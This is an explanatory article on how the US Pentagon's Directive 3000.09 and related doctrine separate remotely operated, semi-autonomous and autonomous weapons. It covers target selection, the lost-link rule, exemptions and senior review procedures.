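# How militaries and regulators have drawn the line between remote operation and autonomy

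## What remote operation and autonomy mean

In remote operation, or teleoperation, a person controls a machine from a distance, directing its actions over a communications link as they happen. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines autonomy at its simplest as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Armed forces, treaty negotiators, export-control bodies and civil regulators have each had to decide where remote operation ends and autonomy begins, usually because a rule depends on the distinction.

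Militaries and regulators have not agreed on what remote operation and autonomy mean. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons began in 2014, and CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, found that they were still hampered by the lack of an agreed definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) similarly complains that different groups use the term for different things.

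A person may direct some of a machine's functions from afar while onboard software handles the rest. Much of the difficulty comes from treating "remotely operated" and "autonomous" as names for two kinds of machine, when both can describe the same one. The same is true of AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions through tools or accounts towards a goal a person has set. An agent may send a message unaided, then wait for approval before it pays a bill. Civilian law now has to classify such software, and the military has been arguing about the underlying problem for longer.

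### One strike, step by step

The American MQ-9 Reaper is one of the clearest cases of remote operation among armed aircraft. The 162nd Wing's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* lists a basic crew of a pilot, who flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and a second crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. The system includes a ground control station and a satellite link.

Suppose such a crew is watching a road for a truck carrying a rocket launcher. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on an unplanned target like this into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Airmen call the sequence the kill chain. It grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, who spoke only of finding, fixing or tracking, and targeting; "engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's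 *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

Finding means detecting something that might be a target. The sensor operator can do this by watching the video, or software can spot vehicles in the picture and point them out to the operator, which engineers call cueing. Fixing means positively identifying the truck and locating it precisely enough to hit. A person can do this by eye, but in air combat beyond visual range, according to Scharre and Horowitz, a computer identifies potential targets, typically from radar, and the pilot has no picture of the other aircraft to check the identification against. Tracking means watching the truck continuously. The operator can do this by steering the camera, or software can keep the truck in the frame. If the crew loses track of the truck, they have to repeat the fix and perhaps find the truck again.

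In the step called "target", staff in an air operations centre check the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and the likely collateral damage, match a weapon to the truck, and obtain approval to attack. This step includes target selection, the decision to engage this particular truck, and most of the later argument concerns that decision. It is technically possible for a machine to make it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and then destroys a target by crashing into it. It flies a search pattern and attacks any radar that meets its criteria, and the person who launched it does not know which radar that will be.

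In the engage step, the order reaches the crew and the weapon leaves the aircraft. The Reaper's sensor operator can mark the truck with an onboard laser (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*), and a laser-guided bomb then flies towards the marked spot. The bomb steers itself, but a person keeps the laser on the target by remote control. A missile with its own seeker can steer to its target without that help. In the assess step, the task is to find out what the strike did, and again a person can study the video or software can compare images from before and after.

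The U.S. Air Force notes that when the aircraft that detects a target is itself armed, the find and fix steps may nearly coincide, and the target and engage steps may follow without lengthy coordination. A legal test based on who selected the target depends on identifying the moment of selection, which may be hard in a fast attack.

Control can also pass from the operator to the weapon during flight. Operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and gave up control only at the final dive. Just Security reports that its guidance could pursue a target they had selected even after the data link failed. Whether the weapon counts as "remotely operated" therefore depends on the step in question.

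### Position, function and sophistication

Scharre and Horowitz trace much of the confusion about "autonomy" to people using the word for three different things: the human's role, the function the machine performs, and the machine's sophistication. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also treats autonomy as having three dimensions.

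Three terms describe a person's role in a machine's operation. A person is "in the loop" when the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for human input before continuing. A person is "on the loop" when the machine performs the function by itself while someone monitors it and can intervene. If nobody can intervene, the human is "out of the loop". The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have on-the-loop modes, in which operators know what the system is engaging and can halt it. They do not approve each shot, because there is no time to do so when a missile is incoming. In 2015, at least 30 countries had or were developing defences of this sort.

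Phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop" mean little unless the writer names the task they refer to. A pilot who fires a homing missile that nobody can recall is out of the loop for the missile's flight. Scharre and Horowitz still count the pilot as in the loop because they are asking about selecting and engaging specific targets, and the pilot chose which aircraft to hit. Two writers who don't name the task can correctly describe the same missile in opposite terms.

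Scharre and Horowitz therefore consider it meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. They compare a mine with a toaster. Both use very simple mechanical switches and run without a human in the loop once activated, but their tasks, and so their risks, are very different. An "autonomous" car may drive itself across town while the passenger still picks the destination. In weapons, machines already home in on targets, time shots and rank threats, and most of these functions worry few people. The dispute is over which functions are critical, and most definitions, including the American ones, settle on selecting and engaging a target. Scharre and Horowitz also suggest replacing "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with "self-targeted" and "human-targeted".

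"Autonomous" can also describe how sophisticated a machine is. In this usage a tripwire or a mechanical thermostat is automatic, a more complex machine that follows rules is automated, and only a machine that learns, or whose behavior nobody could predict by inspecting its code, is autonomous. Of the three ideas, this one is probably the least useful for law, because no clear boundary separates the grades and a type of machine can move between them as its technology changes. In 2015 self-driving cars could pass as an example of rule-based automation, but many driving systems now rely on trained neural networks. By this measure the car has become autonomous, although the passenger's role has not changed.

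Two anti-radar weapons show that a weapon's sophistication reveals little about how much control people have over it. The American HARM missile has a range of about 90 kilometres and stays in the air for roughly four and a half minutes, so the crew must fire it at a radar they already know about or risk wasting it. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can cover 500 kilometres and fly for at least 2.7 hours. A loitering munition's sensor and software need not be more sophisticated than a homing missile's, but its longer flying time lets it search a larger area, so a commander can launch a Harpy with no particular radar in mind.

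### Ten levels, and the case against them

Engineers have often tried to measure autonomy on a single numbered scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the best-known one. It was an MIT study of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and it dealt with underwater search and recovery, not weapons.

Divers were reaching their limits in deep water, and no robot could do the work alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer handles short stretches of a task while a person monitors the computer, reprograms it or takes over. In one laboratory set-up of the period, an operator guided a robot arm onto a nut. The computer then turned the nut, pulled on it, used the resistance to determine whether it had come free, and repeated these steps if it had not. The operator could take over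 at any point.

The scale describes the ways in which a person and a computer can divide such work. In the wording that later writers usually quote, it runs roughly like this:

1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
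6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It acts on its own throughout and disregards the person.

The scale draws useful distinctions for a single decision. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person objects in time. The boundary between having a human "in the loop" and "on the loop" falls at about the same place.

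Problems arose when planners assigned a single level of autonomy to a whole vehicle. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of these levels and, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), told the department to abandon the levels. A mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous. Each may divide the work between person and computer differently, and the division may change during the mission, so a drone can operate at several levels at once.

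The Defense Science Board also thought that the military had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing how a person and a computer interact at a given moment, but planners had used it as a development roadmap on which a higher number meant progress. The Board said that developers then focused on computer functions instead of asking what people and machines could best do together, and that the resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to fill the gaps.

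The Board also believed that talk of levels added to commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It said that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree, but that is true only if "supervise" is read broadly. Nobody oversees the Harpy's choice of radar, for example, although a person sets its criteria before launch.

The task force wanted designers to replace levels with a statement, for each cognitive function, of whether the person or the computer performs it. Designers were to do this for each rank of user, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander, and for each phase of the mission. They were also to make trade-offs explicit, such as more precise results in familiar situations against a greater risk of failure in unfamiliar ones. The advice was taken up in at least some places. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing for industry, opens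 with the Board's definition and framework. Numbered levels remained in use elsewhere, notably in driving automation and in recent schemes for AI agents.

The Board was addressing people who design and buy machines, and its objection applies only partly to law. A rule can avoid the main problem by setting a level for one named function, as in "no weapon release above level 5", rather than for a whole drone, which has no single level.

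### What a definition is for

A legal definition of autonomy may determine whether a system must be reviewed, banned or licensed, and it may help to assign liability. A line that suits one of these purposes can be wrong for another.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons used its definition to determine which weapons required safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists reported that November that the directive's stated aim was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. A broad definition does fairly little harm for that purpose, because an innocuous weapon that falls under it only has to go through some extra testing and paperwork.

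A ban with a definition this broad would outlaw many existing weapons. If "autonomous weapon" covers anything that fires without a person's approval of each shot, the ban outlaws the missile defences of some 30 countries. If homing counts as selecting a target, the ban also covers the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Scharre and Horowitz argue that autonomous weapons generally do not exist yet, so a definition that captures large numbers of weapons in service is almost certainly wrong. Their argument assumes that only future weapons deserve concern, but some critics had already suggested that a missile with a seeker selects its own target. Anyone who drafts a ban still has to say which existing weapons it would outlaw.

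Export officials have to judge a product before the buyer uses it. They can check its range, payload or software functions against a specification, but how a foreign army will use it is much harder to verify. Scharre and Horowitz insist that doctrine and procedures matter alongside technical specifications, because doctrine and procedures help to determine whether a person has chosen the target. A licensing rule may have to leave out some of these factors, and so be less accurate, for officials to be able to apply it.

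Classifying a weapon as human-targeted may do little to settle who is liable for the harm it causes. Some cruise missiles fly for several hours, and nobody may have a current view of the target when they arrive. A reviewer can reasonably class such a missile as human-targeted because a person chose the building. But if civilians have moved into the building in the meantime, blame depends more on what that person knew at launch and whether the missile had a link through which someone could have redirected it, as the Block IV Tomahawk does.

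## How the Pentagon's directive tells semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

American policy uses the terms "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" for the weapon systems that Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz would call human-targeted and self-targeted. Both terms come from Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a revised version in January 2023. Both Scharre and Horowitz worked on the policy. Scharre led the group that drafted the first version, and Horowitz presented the second to reporters as director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

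Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). An official news story by Garamone (2023), *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Both descriptions are broadly fair about which weapons need special approval, but the revisers also rewrote several definitions, and some hard cases depend on the new wording.

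Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, while a purely semi-autonomous weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

### The two texts compared

The table lists the main terms of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) alongside those of the revised version (2023).

| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
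|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | After activation, can select and engage targets with no further action by a human operator | Same test, with "operator" for "human operator" |
| Supervised autonomous weapon system | "Human-supervised": operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable | Same test, under the name "operator-supervised" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Intended to engage only the targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected | Same test, with "operator" for "human operator" |
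| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or specific group is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target or specific group for engagement |
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group, such as one tank formation, but not a class or model of target |
| Platform with no operator on board | "Unmanned platform": the operator is not physically on it | "Remotely operated platform": an operator who is not on it actively controls it |
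| Lost communications | A rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No equivalent rule |

The directive classes an operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, although people often describe it as something between semi-autonomous and autonomous. The operator can stop the weapon, but it does not need the operator to act before it fires. The Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems are therefore autonomous in their on-the-loop modes.

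Removing the word "human" changes little, because both versions of the directive define an operator as a person. Software therefore cannot be an operator. If an AI agent picked a target and passed it to a missile, no operator would have selected that target, even if the missile followed the agent's instructions exactly.

The 2023 definition of target selection is harder to interpret than the 2012 one because it replaces "determination", which means a decision, with "identification", which could mean only recognition. Suppose that software watching a Reaper's video feed marks one truck out of forty as the one with the rocket launcher, and the crew approves an attack after a quick look. Under the 2012 wording, the crew selected the truck. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that the software selected it by identifying it for engagement. That argument probably fails, because the same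 glossary lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify "potential targets" as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select.

The revised directive's most useful addition is its definition of a "specific target group". Once an operator has selected such a group, such as a formation of tanks, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack any tank in it, so the size of the permitted group determines how much the weapon may choose. The 2012 directive left the phrase undefined, and a lawyer could have argued that every enemy tank of one model in a given valley formed a group. The revision gives a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks and flotilla of vessels as examples, and excludes general classes and specific types of target.

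The Harpy is fairly clearly autonomous under the directive, because the person who launches it selects only a type of radar, which is not a specific target group. Just Security also describes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, although it dates from the early 1990s.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so a single weapon can meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700, drones from the American company Anduril that can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage. For senior review, the 2023 text gives priority to intended use and requires review of any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

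### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

Both versions list functions that can run without an operator while the weapon stays semi-autonomous. Applied to the truck with the rocket launcher, they are:

- **Acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets.** Software can find vehicles in the video, keep them in the frame and label one of them as a rocket launcher.
- **Cueing.** It can draw the crew's attention to that truck.
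- **Prioritising selected targets.** If the crew has chosen three trucks, software can put the one that is about to fire at the top of the list.
- **Timing the shot.** A computer can choose the moment to fire.
- **Terminal guidance.** The missile can steer itself to the truck in the last part of its flight.

The list is not exhaustive, but a weapon with any of these functions counts as semi-autonomous only if the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets and target groups. Software could therefore carry out most of the six-step kill chain without making the weapon autonomous, because the classification depends on one decision within one of those steps.

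The third item covers only targets that an operator has already selected. Software that ranks candidates before the operator selects one would presumably count as cueing. A crew with little time may simply take the top candidate, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous under the directive.

The directive also classes some "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, including missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies towards an area and switches on its seeker. The seeker covers only a limited patch, which engineers call its acquisition basket, and the missile homes in on a suitable target inside it. Nobody confirms that this is the target the operator had in mind. Instead, the directive relies on crews following tactics and procedures that maximise the probability that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected.

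This makes the classification depend partly on where and when the weapon is launched. A crew that fires an anti-ship missile at a lone frigate in open water can be fairly sure what its seeker will find. If they fire the same missile into a crowded strait, it may lock on to a ship that nobody selected. The directive gives no minimum figure for the probability. "Maximize" is also a weak requirement, since a crew could do its best and still have poor odds.

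### Where a remotely piloted armed drone falls

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, gives remotely operated armed drones as an example of semi-autonomous weapons under the directive. This classification is correct for the Reaper in its usual role, because the crew selects the target, though onboard software may help with the rest of the attack.

"Remotely operated" describes who controls the platform, while "semi-autonomous" describes who selects the targets. The directive's revisers seem to have understood this difference, since their exclusion for unarmed platforms covers both remotely operated and crewed ones, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous.

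A drone crew could fly an aircraft by hand for an entire mission while its software picked out and attacked any truck that matched a stored image. The platform would be remotely operated, but the weapon system would be autonomous. Conversely, if an aircraft flew itself from take-off to landing but attacked only a truck that an operator had selected, its weapon system would be semi-autonomous. That aircraft would probably not be a "remotely operated platform" under the 2023 definition, because nobody would be actively controlling it. Under the 2012 definition, it would simply have been an unmanned platform.

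The directive has no category for weapons that are only remotely operated. Read literally, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon doesn't require any autonomy, since a weapon that a person steers by hand throughout also engages only the targets that person has selected. But a separate list excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, and gives laser-guided and wire-guided ones as examples. So when the Reaper's sensor operator holds a laser on the truck for a bomb to follow, the directive doesn't cover the bomb, though it would cover a missile with its own seeker fired from the same aircraft at the same truck.

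### When the link fails

An enemy can jam the link between a drone and its crew, and the 2012 directive covered that situation with a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage anything that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The directive allowed a missile that lost its data link to continue towards a truck the crew had already chosen, but not to switch to another one. A Switchblade 600 that keeps pursuing its selected target after the link fails would have complied.

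The directive put this rule in its list of weapons that could skip senior review, so in practice a weapon had to meet it only to qualify for that exemption. A company could still propose a drone that would look for new targets after the enemy had jammed its communications, but three of the department's most senior officials would have had to approve it.

The Department of Defense did not carry the rule over into the 2023 text. Two other provisions do some of the same work:

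1. Every weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A drone with no link cannot get further input, so it has to break off. This does not help much when the drone is still within its limits.
2. A semi-autonomous weapon can skip senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link has such a mode.

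In *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the revision, Scharre (2023) identified the language about modes as new and explained that any weapon with an autonomous mode must now go through review. He annotated only the changes he thought most significant, and his note on this paragraph does not mention that the lost-link rule is missing. Perhaps he thought the new language made the rule unnecessary.

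The 2012 and 2023 texts treat a drone deliberately designed to hunt alone in roughly the same way. They differ more on a drone that does so because of a design fault. Under the 2012 text, that fault would have broken an explicit rule. Under the 2023 text, the drone arguably remains semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode, and the general duty to minimise failures and their consequences applies instead. Both glossaries list degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, but the 2023 glossary is the first to explain what minimising failure means: reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. A judgement about acceptable risk has thus partly replaced the specific design rule.

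### What the directive leaves out

Both versions of the directive exclude cyber systems, unarmed platforms with no operator on board, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. The 2023 version also excludes unarmed platforms with people on board and states that it does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Some of the excluded items would probably not have met the definition of an autonomous weapon anyway. An unguided shell, for example, does not select a target. On a literal reading, however, an armed mine selects and engages a target without an operator. Without the exclusion, the Pentagon would have had to decide whether setting off a pressure plate counts as selecting a target. The drafters probably excluded mines because a separate body of law and policy already covers them.

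The directive excludes cyber systems. It therefore does not apply to a program that gets into an enemy network, chooses which computers to disable and disables them, even though this is very close to selecting and engaging targets. The directive may also not cover software that recommends targets to a commander, if the Pentagon does not regard that software as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes widening the definition to cover software that commands weapons.

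A highly autonomous system can therefore fall outside the directive. The exclusions reflect what the Pentagon wanted this policy to regulate, and a lawmaker who copied the definition without them would write a much broader rule.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revision kept this phrase. According to Scharre, it had been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and changing it would have been very significant.

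The phrase does not require a human in the loop, though people, including some in the military, have often read it that way. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's office for countering drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and says he is "simply wrong".

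The directive's text supports CSIS. The 2012 version let human-supervised weapons select and engage incoming threats without anyone authorising each shot, and it set out a procedure for approving other autonomous weapons. If the directive had required an operator to authorise every engagement, no autonomous weapon could have complied and the procedure would have been pointless. Horowitz made a similar point about the revised version, telling reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

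The directive mentions commanders as well as operators, and it refers to the use of force in general, not to each shot. An officer who sends a weapon into an area after considering what it will attack and who else is there may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even if nobody is watching when it fires. Pelini's mistake is understandable, because the word "judgment" suggests a person looking at a target and deciding.

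In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that the directive's standard for human judgment was deliberately flexible, because the right level changes with the environment. Just Security lists the weapon's function, the ways it might fail, the time available and the surroundings among the relevant factors. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles might reasonably leave each shot to a computer, but that would be much harder to justify in a town.

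To make judgment possible in practice, the directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status, and activate or deactivate its functions by a clear procedure. The revision added that the controls should make clear which actions the operator must take and which the weapon will take. It also added a requirement that weapons complete their engagements within a geographic area, where the 2012 text had mentioned only time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But he notes that testing and training now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave properly, a softer requirement than the earlier one to "ensure" it.

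According to Just Security, the directive can naturally be read to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This reading and Horowitz's can both be right, because the directive neither bans such weapons nor gives them standing permission. Officials would have to approve each one.

Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive requires an "appropriate" level of judgment but sets no minimum, which gives critics little to hold the Pentagon to. The standard is more workable for the officials who apply it, because they examine one weapon at a time and can ask about its targets, surroundings and users. A court or outside inspector would find it much harder to say that a given level of judgment was not appropriate.

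### When the target group scatters

Just Security uses a hypothetical attack to test the 2023 definition of "specific target group". Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. At launch the swarm appears to be semi-autonomous, since people have selected one formation. By the time the swarm reaches the area, the tanks have split up to take cover, which raises the question of whether it may now search for them one by one.

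The definition does not settle this, because "a particular formation of enemy tanks" can mean at least three things.

It might mean the individual vehicles. If reconnaissance saw twelve tanks, the commander selected those twelve, and they remain the selected targets wherever they go. A swarm that finds and attacks them is still semi-autonomous, provided it can tell them from other tanks. It could do this if a drone had kept each one in view since the sighting. Tracking is on the list of permitted functions. But a swarm that arrives with only a stored image of that model of tank cannot distinguish the twelve from a thirteenth that was never in the formation. In practice it would be attacking a type of target, which the definition rules out, so it would be acting as an autonomous weapon.

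It might instead mean the formation as a unit. The commander approved an attack on a body of tanks moving together, perhaps because there were no civilians near it. When the tanks separate, that body no longer exists and the approval lapses. If the swarm then picks a tank, it is making its own selection and so acting autonomously, even if it can recognise the original tanks. To remain semi-autonomous, it would have to break off the attack or ask an operator to select again.

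The phrase might also be stretched to mean any tank in the area where the formation was last seen. On a loose reading, the area's boundary could make the group "discrete", and the swarm would remain semi-autonomous. This is the weakest reading. A tank that drove into the area after the launch would become a target although nobody had seen or selected it. The area could also be very large. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in the 20 minutes before the launch alone, so a circle sure to contain all the tanks when the swarm arrived would cover more than 300 square kilometres. The revisers also excluded classes of target, and "any tank in this circle" is still a class.

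The reading based on individual vehicles fits the text best, since the glossary refers to a discrete group of potential targets and the targets are the tanks. The reading based on the unit better preserves the commander's judgment. Just Security raises a similar concern, suggesting that a search for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. It also says it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible if the swarm then violated the laws of war.

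A working communications link would remove most of the difficulty, because an operator could look at the scattered tanks on a screen and select some of them. The 2012 lost-link rule barred a jammed swarm from attacking targets that an operator had not previously selected, but it would not have settled this case, because the three readings differ on whether the operator had selected the scattered tanks.

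The Pentagon has to classify the drone swarm before development and again before fielding, so reviewers must look at what the swarm is designed to do if the tank formation is gone. If it turns back or requests instructions, the Pentagon can classify it as semi-autonomous. If it searches for similar tanks nearby, it has an autonomous mode, and the Pentagon must treat it as an autonomous weapon even if it never uses that mode in combat.

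### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue the update and required a review every year after that, to keep up with AI's capabilities. "Department of War" has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

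CSIS describes the yearly schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), already required the department to reissue, cancel or recertify it. Lawfare, a national security law publication, links the 2023 revision to the end of the directive's ten-year term in 2022.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. Xinhua reporter Tan (2026), citing the Washington Post, wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that the Pentagon was revising the directive but that the government had not published a new version by late September. The 2023 definitions still appear to be the current public ones.

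The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for the removal of unnecessary barriers to their rapid deployment. It does not define an autonomous weapon or specify who must select a target. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. This test differs from the directive's. A missile defence system that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can shut it down might well be controllable under the memorandum, yet it is autonomous under the 2023 definitions.

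The revisers could add controllability as a requirement and leave the definitions as they are. If they made it the basis for classifying weapons, classification would depend mainly on whether someone can still correct the machine, rather than on who selected the target. In July, Just Security had asked for a narrower change, a clearer statement of how tightly bounded a specific target group must be. The brigade in its example would then know whether the drones may go after the scattered tanks.

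## What reviews a weapon must pass once it is classified

Under American policy, the main consequence of classifying a weapon as autonomous is that it must go through a senior review. Three senior Pentagon officials decide whether the military may develop the weapon, and later whether troops may use it. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes this from the legal review, in which lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, and from testing, which establishes what the weapon can do. A semi-autonomous weapon skips the senior review but still goes through the other two.

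### Two rounds of approval

The first round of review comes before formal development, which begins at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. The second comes before fielding, meaning operational use rather than tests or exercises. Laboratory work and experimental prototypes need neither. In early 2023 this exemption covered some of the most advanced American projects, including the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*.

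All three officials have to approve each time. The 2023 directive from the Department of Defense sets out what they must verify, and the main items are these:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
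| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably made it possible |
| Time and area | The weapon ends an engagement or asks for input if it cannot stay within its limits | No separate item |
| Bystanders | Design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Results under realistic conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
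| Monitoring | No separate item | A system for noticing changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

A proposed drone that would search for rocket launchers and attack them unaided would face two rounds of review. In the first, its sponsors need a design that lets a commander limit the search, for example to one valley for one hour. In the second, they need test results, trained crews and working controls. They do not need an operator to approve each shot, because the required human judgment can be exercised in the decision to deploy the weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

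Only the first-round list includes risks to non-targets. Their omission from the second list is slightly odd, because a design can change a good deal before fielding. The second list does, however, require that crews be able to use the weapon in accordance with the law of war.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need if one of the officials who sign off on it requests a waiver. Under the 2012 directive, the waiver could not remove the legal review (Congressional Research Service, 2022). The 2023 text drops that exception, so the deputy secretary can now waive the requirement that senior officials confirm the legal review is complete. This probably matters less than it seems to, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

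Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, AGORA's online copy of part of the annual defence act. The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

### Who decides that a weapon needs review

The 2023 revision added a one-page flowchart. Officials using it ask whether an earlier approval already covers the weapon, whether the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon, and whether it meets any of the other exemptions. If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process.

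The revision also set up a working group with members from the Pentagon's policy, research, acquisition, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the three officials during a review. It also advises the armed services, if they ask, on whether a weapon needs one. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old directive had not made clear how to start a review or whom to approach. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the new procedure gave project managers a green light, since they would know which criteria to meet.

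The directive does not require the working group or the three officials to confirm a decision that a weapon is exempt. Acquisition guidance must require a written record of that decision before development and again before fielding. In practice, the organisation that wants the weapon may also classify it. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity on who determines whether a review is necessary.

### What the exemptions change

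Four classes of weapon can skip the senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against attacks that are very fast or involve many threats at once. They may target equipment but not people.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment.
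4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Jamming a drone's radio would be an example.

The exemption for defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles was new in 2023, and it is broader than the one for bases and crewed platforms because it does not require the attack to be fast or massed. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that a robot dog carrying supplies could now have an autonomous cannon without senior approval. If it came near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it did not target humans, though tanks usually have people inside. Almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as "defending" it.

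The exemption in Kallenborn's example applies only if an operator can stop the cannon. Commanders also need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of its exemption, so a unit could not openly send the robot out to hunt tanks. Even so, the cannon is an autonomous weapon under both versions of the directive, and only the 2012 version would have required the three officials to review it. The revisers changed which weapons need that review without changing the glossary definition.

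They also extended the exemption for bases and crewed platforms to "networked defense", in which the weapon can be far from the place it protects. Breaking Defense took this to mean that the weapon may still fire if the network fails and no supervisor is on site. That reading is debatable because, by definition, operators must be able to stop such a weapon even during a failure, which they cannot do if the link is dead. The Pentagon could reply that the definition concerns the design, which did include a link. The disagreement could have serious consequences, since Patriot launchers fired in error in 2003.

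### How many reviews have taken place

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the Pentagon had granted waivers. The first explanation is fairly plausible because the exemptions cover the air-defence modes of Aegis and Patriot, which are among the clearest examples of autonomy in service.

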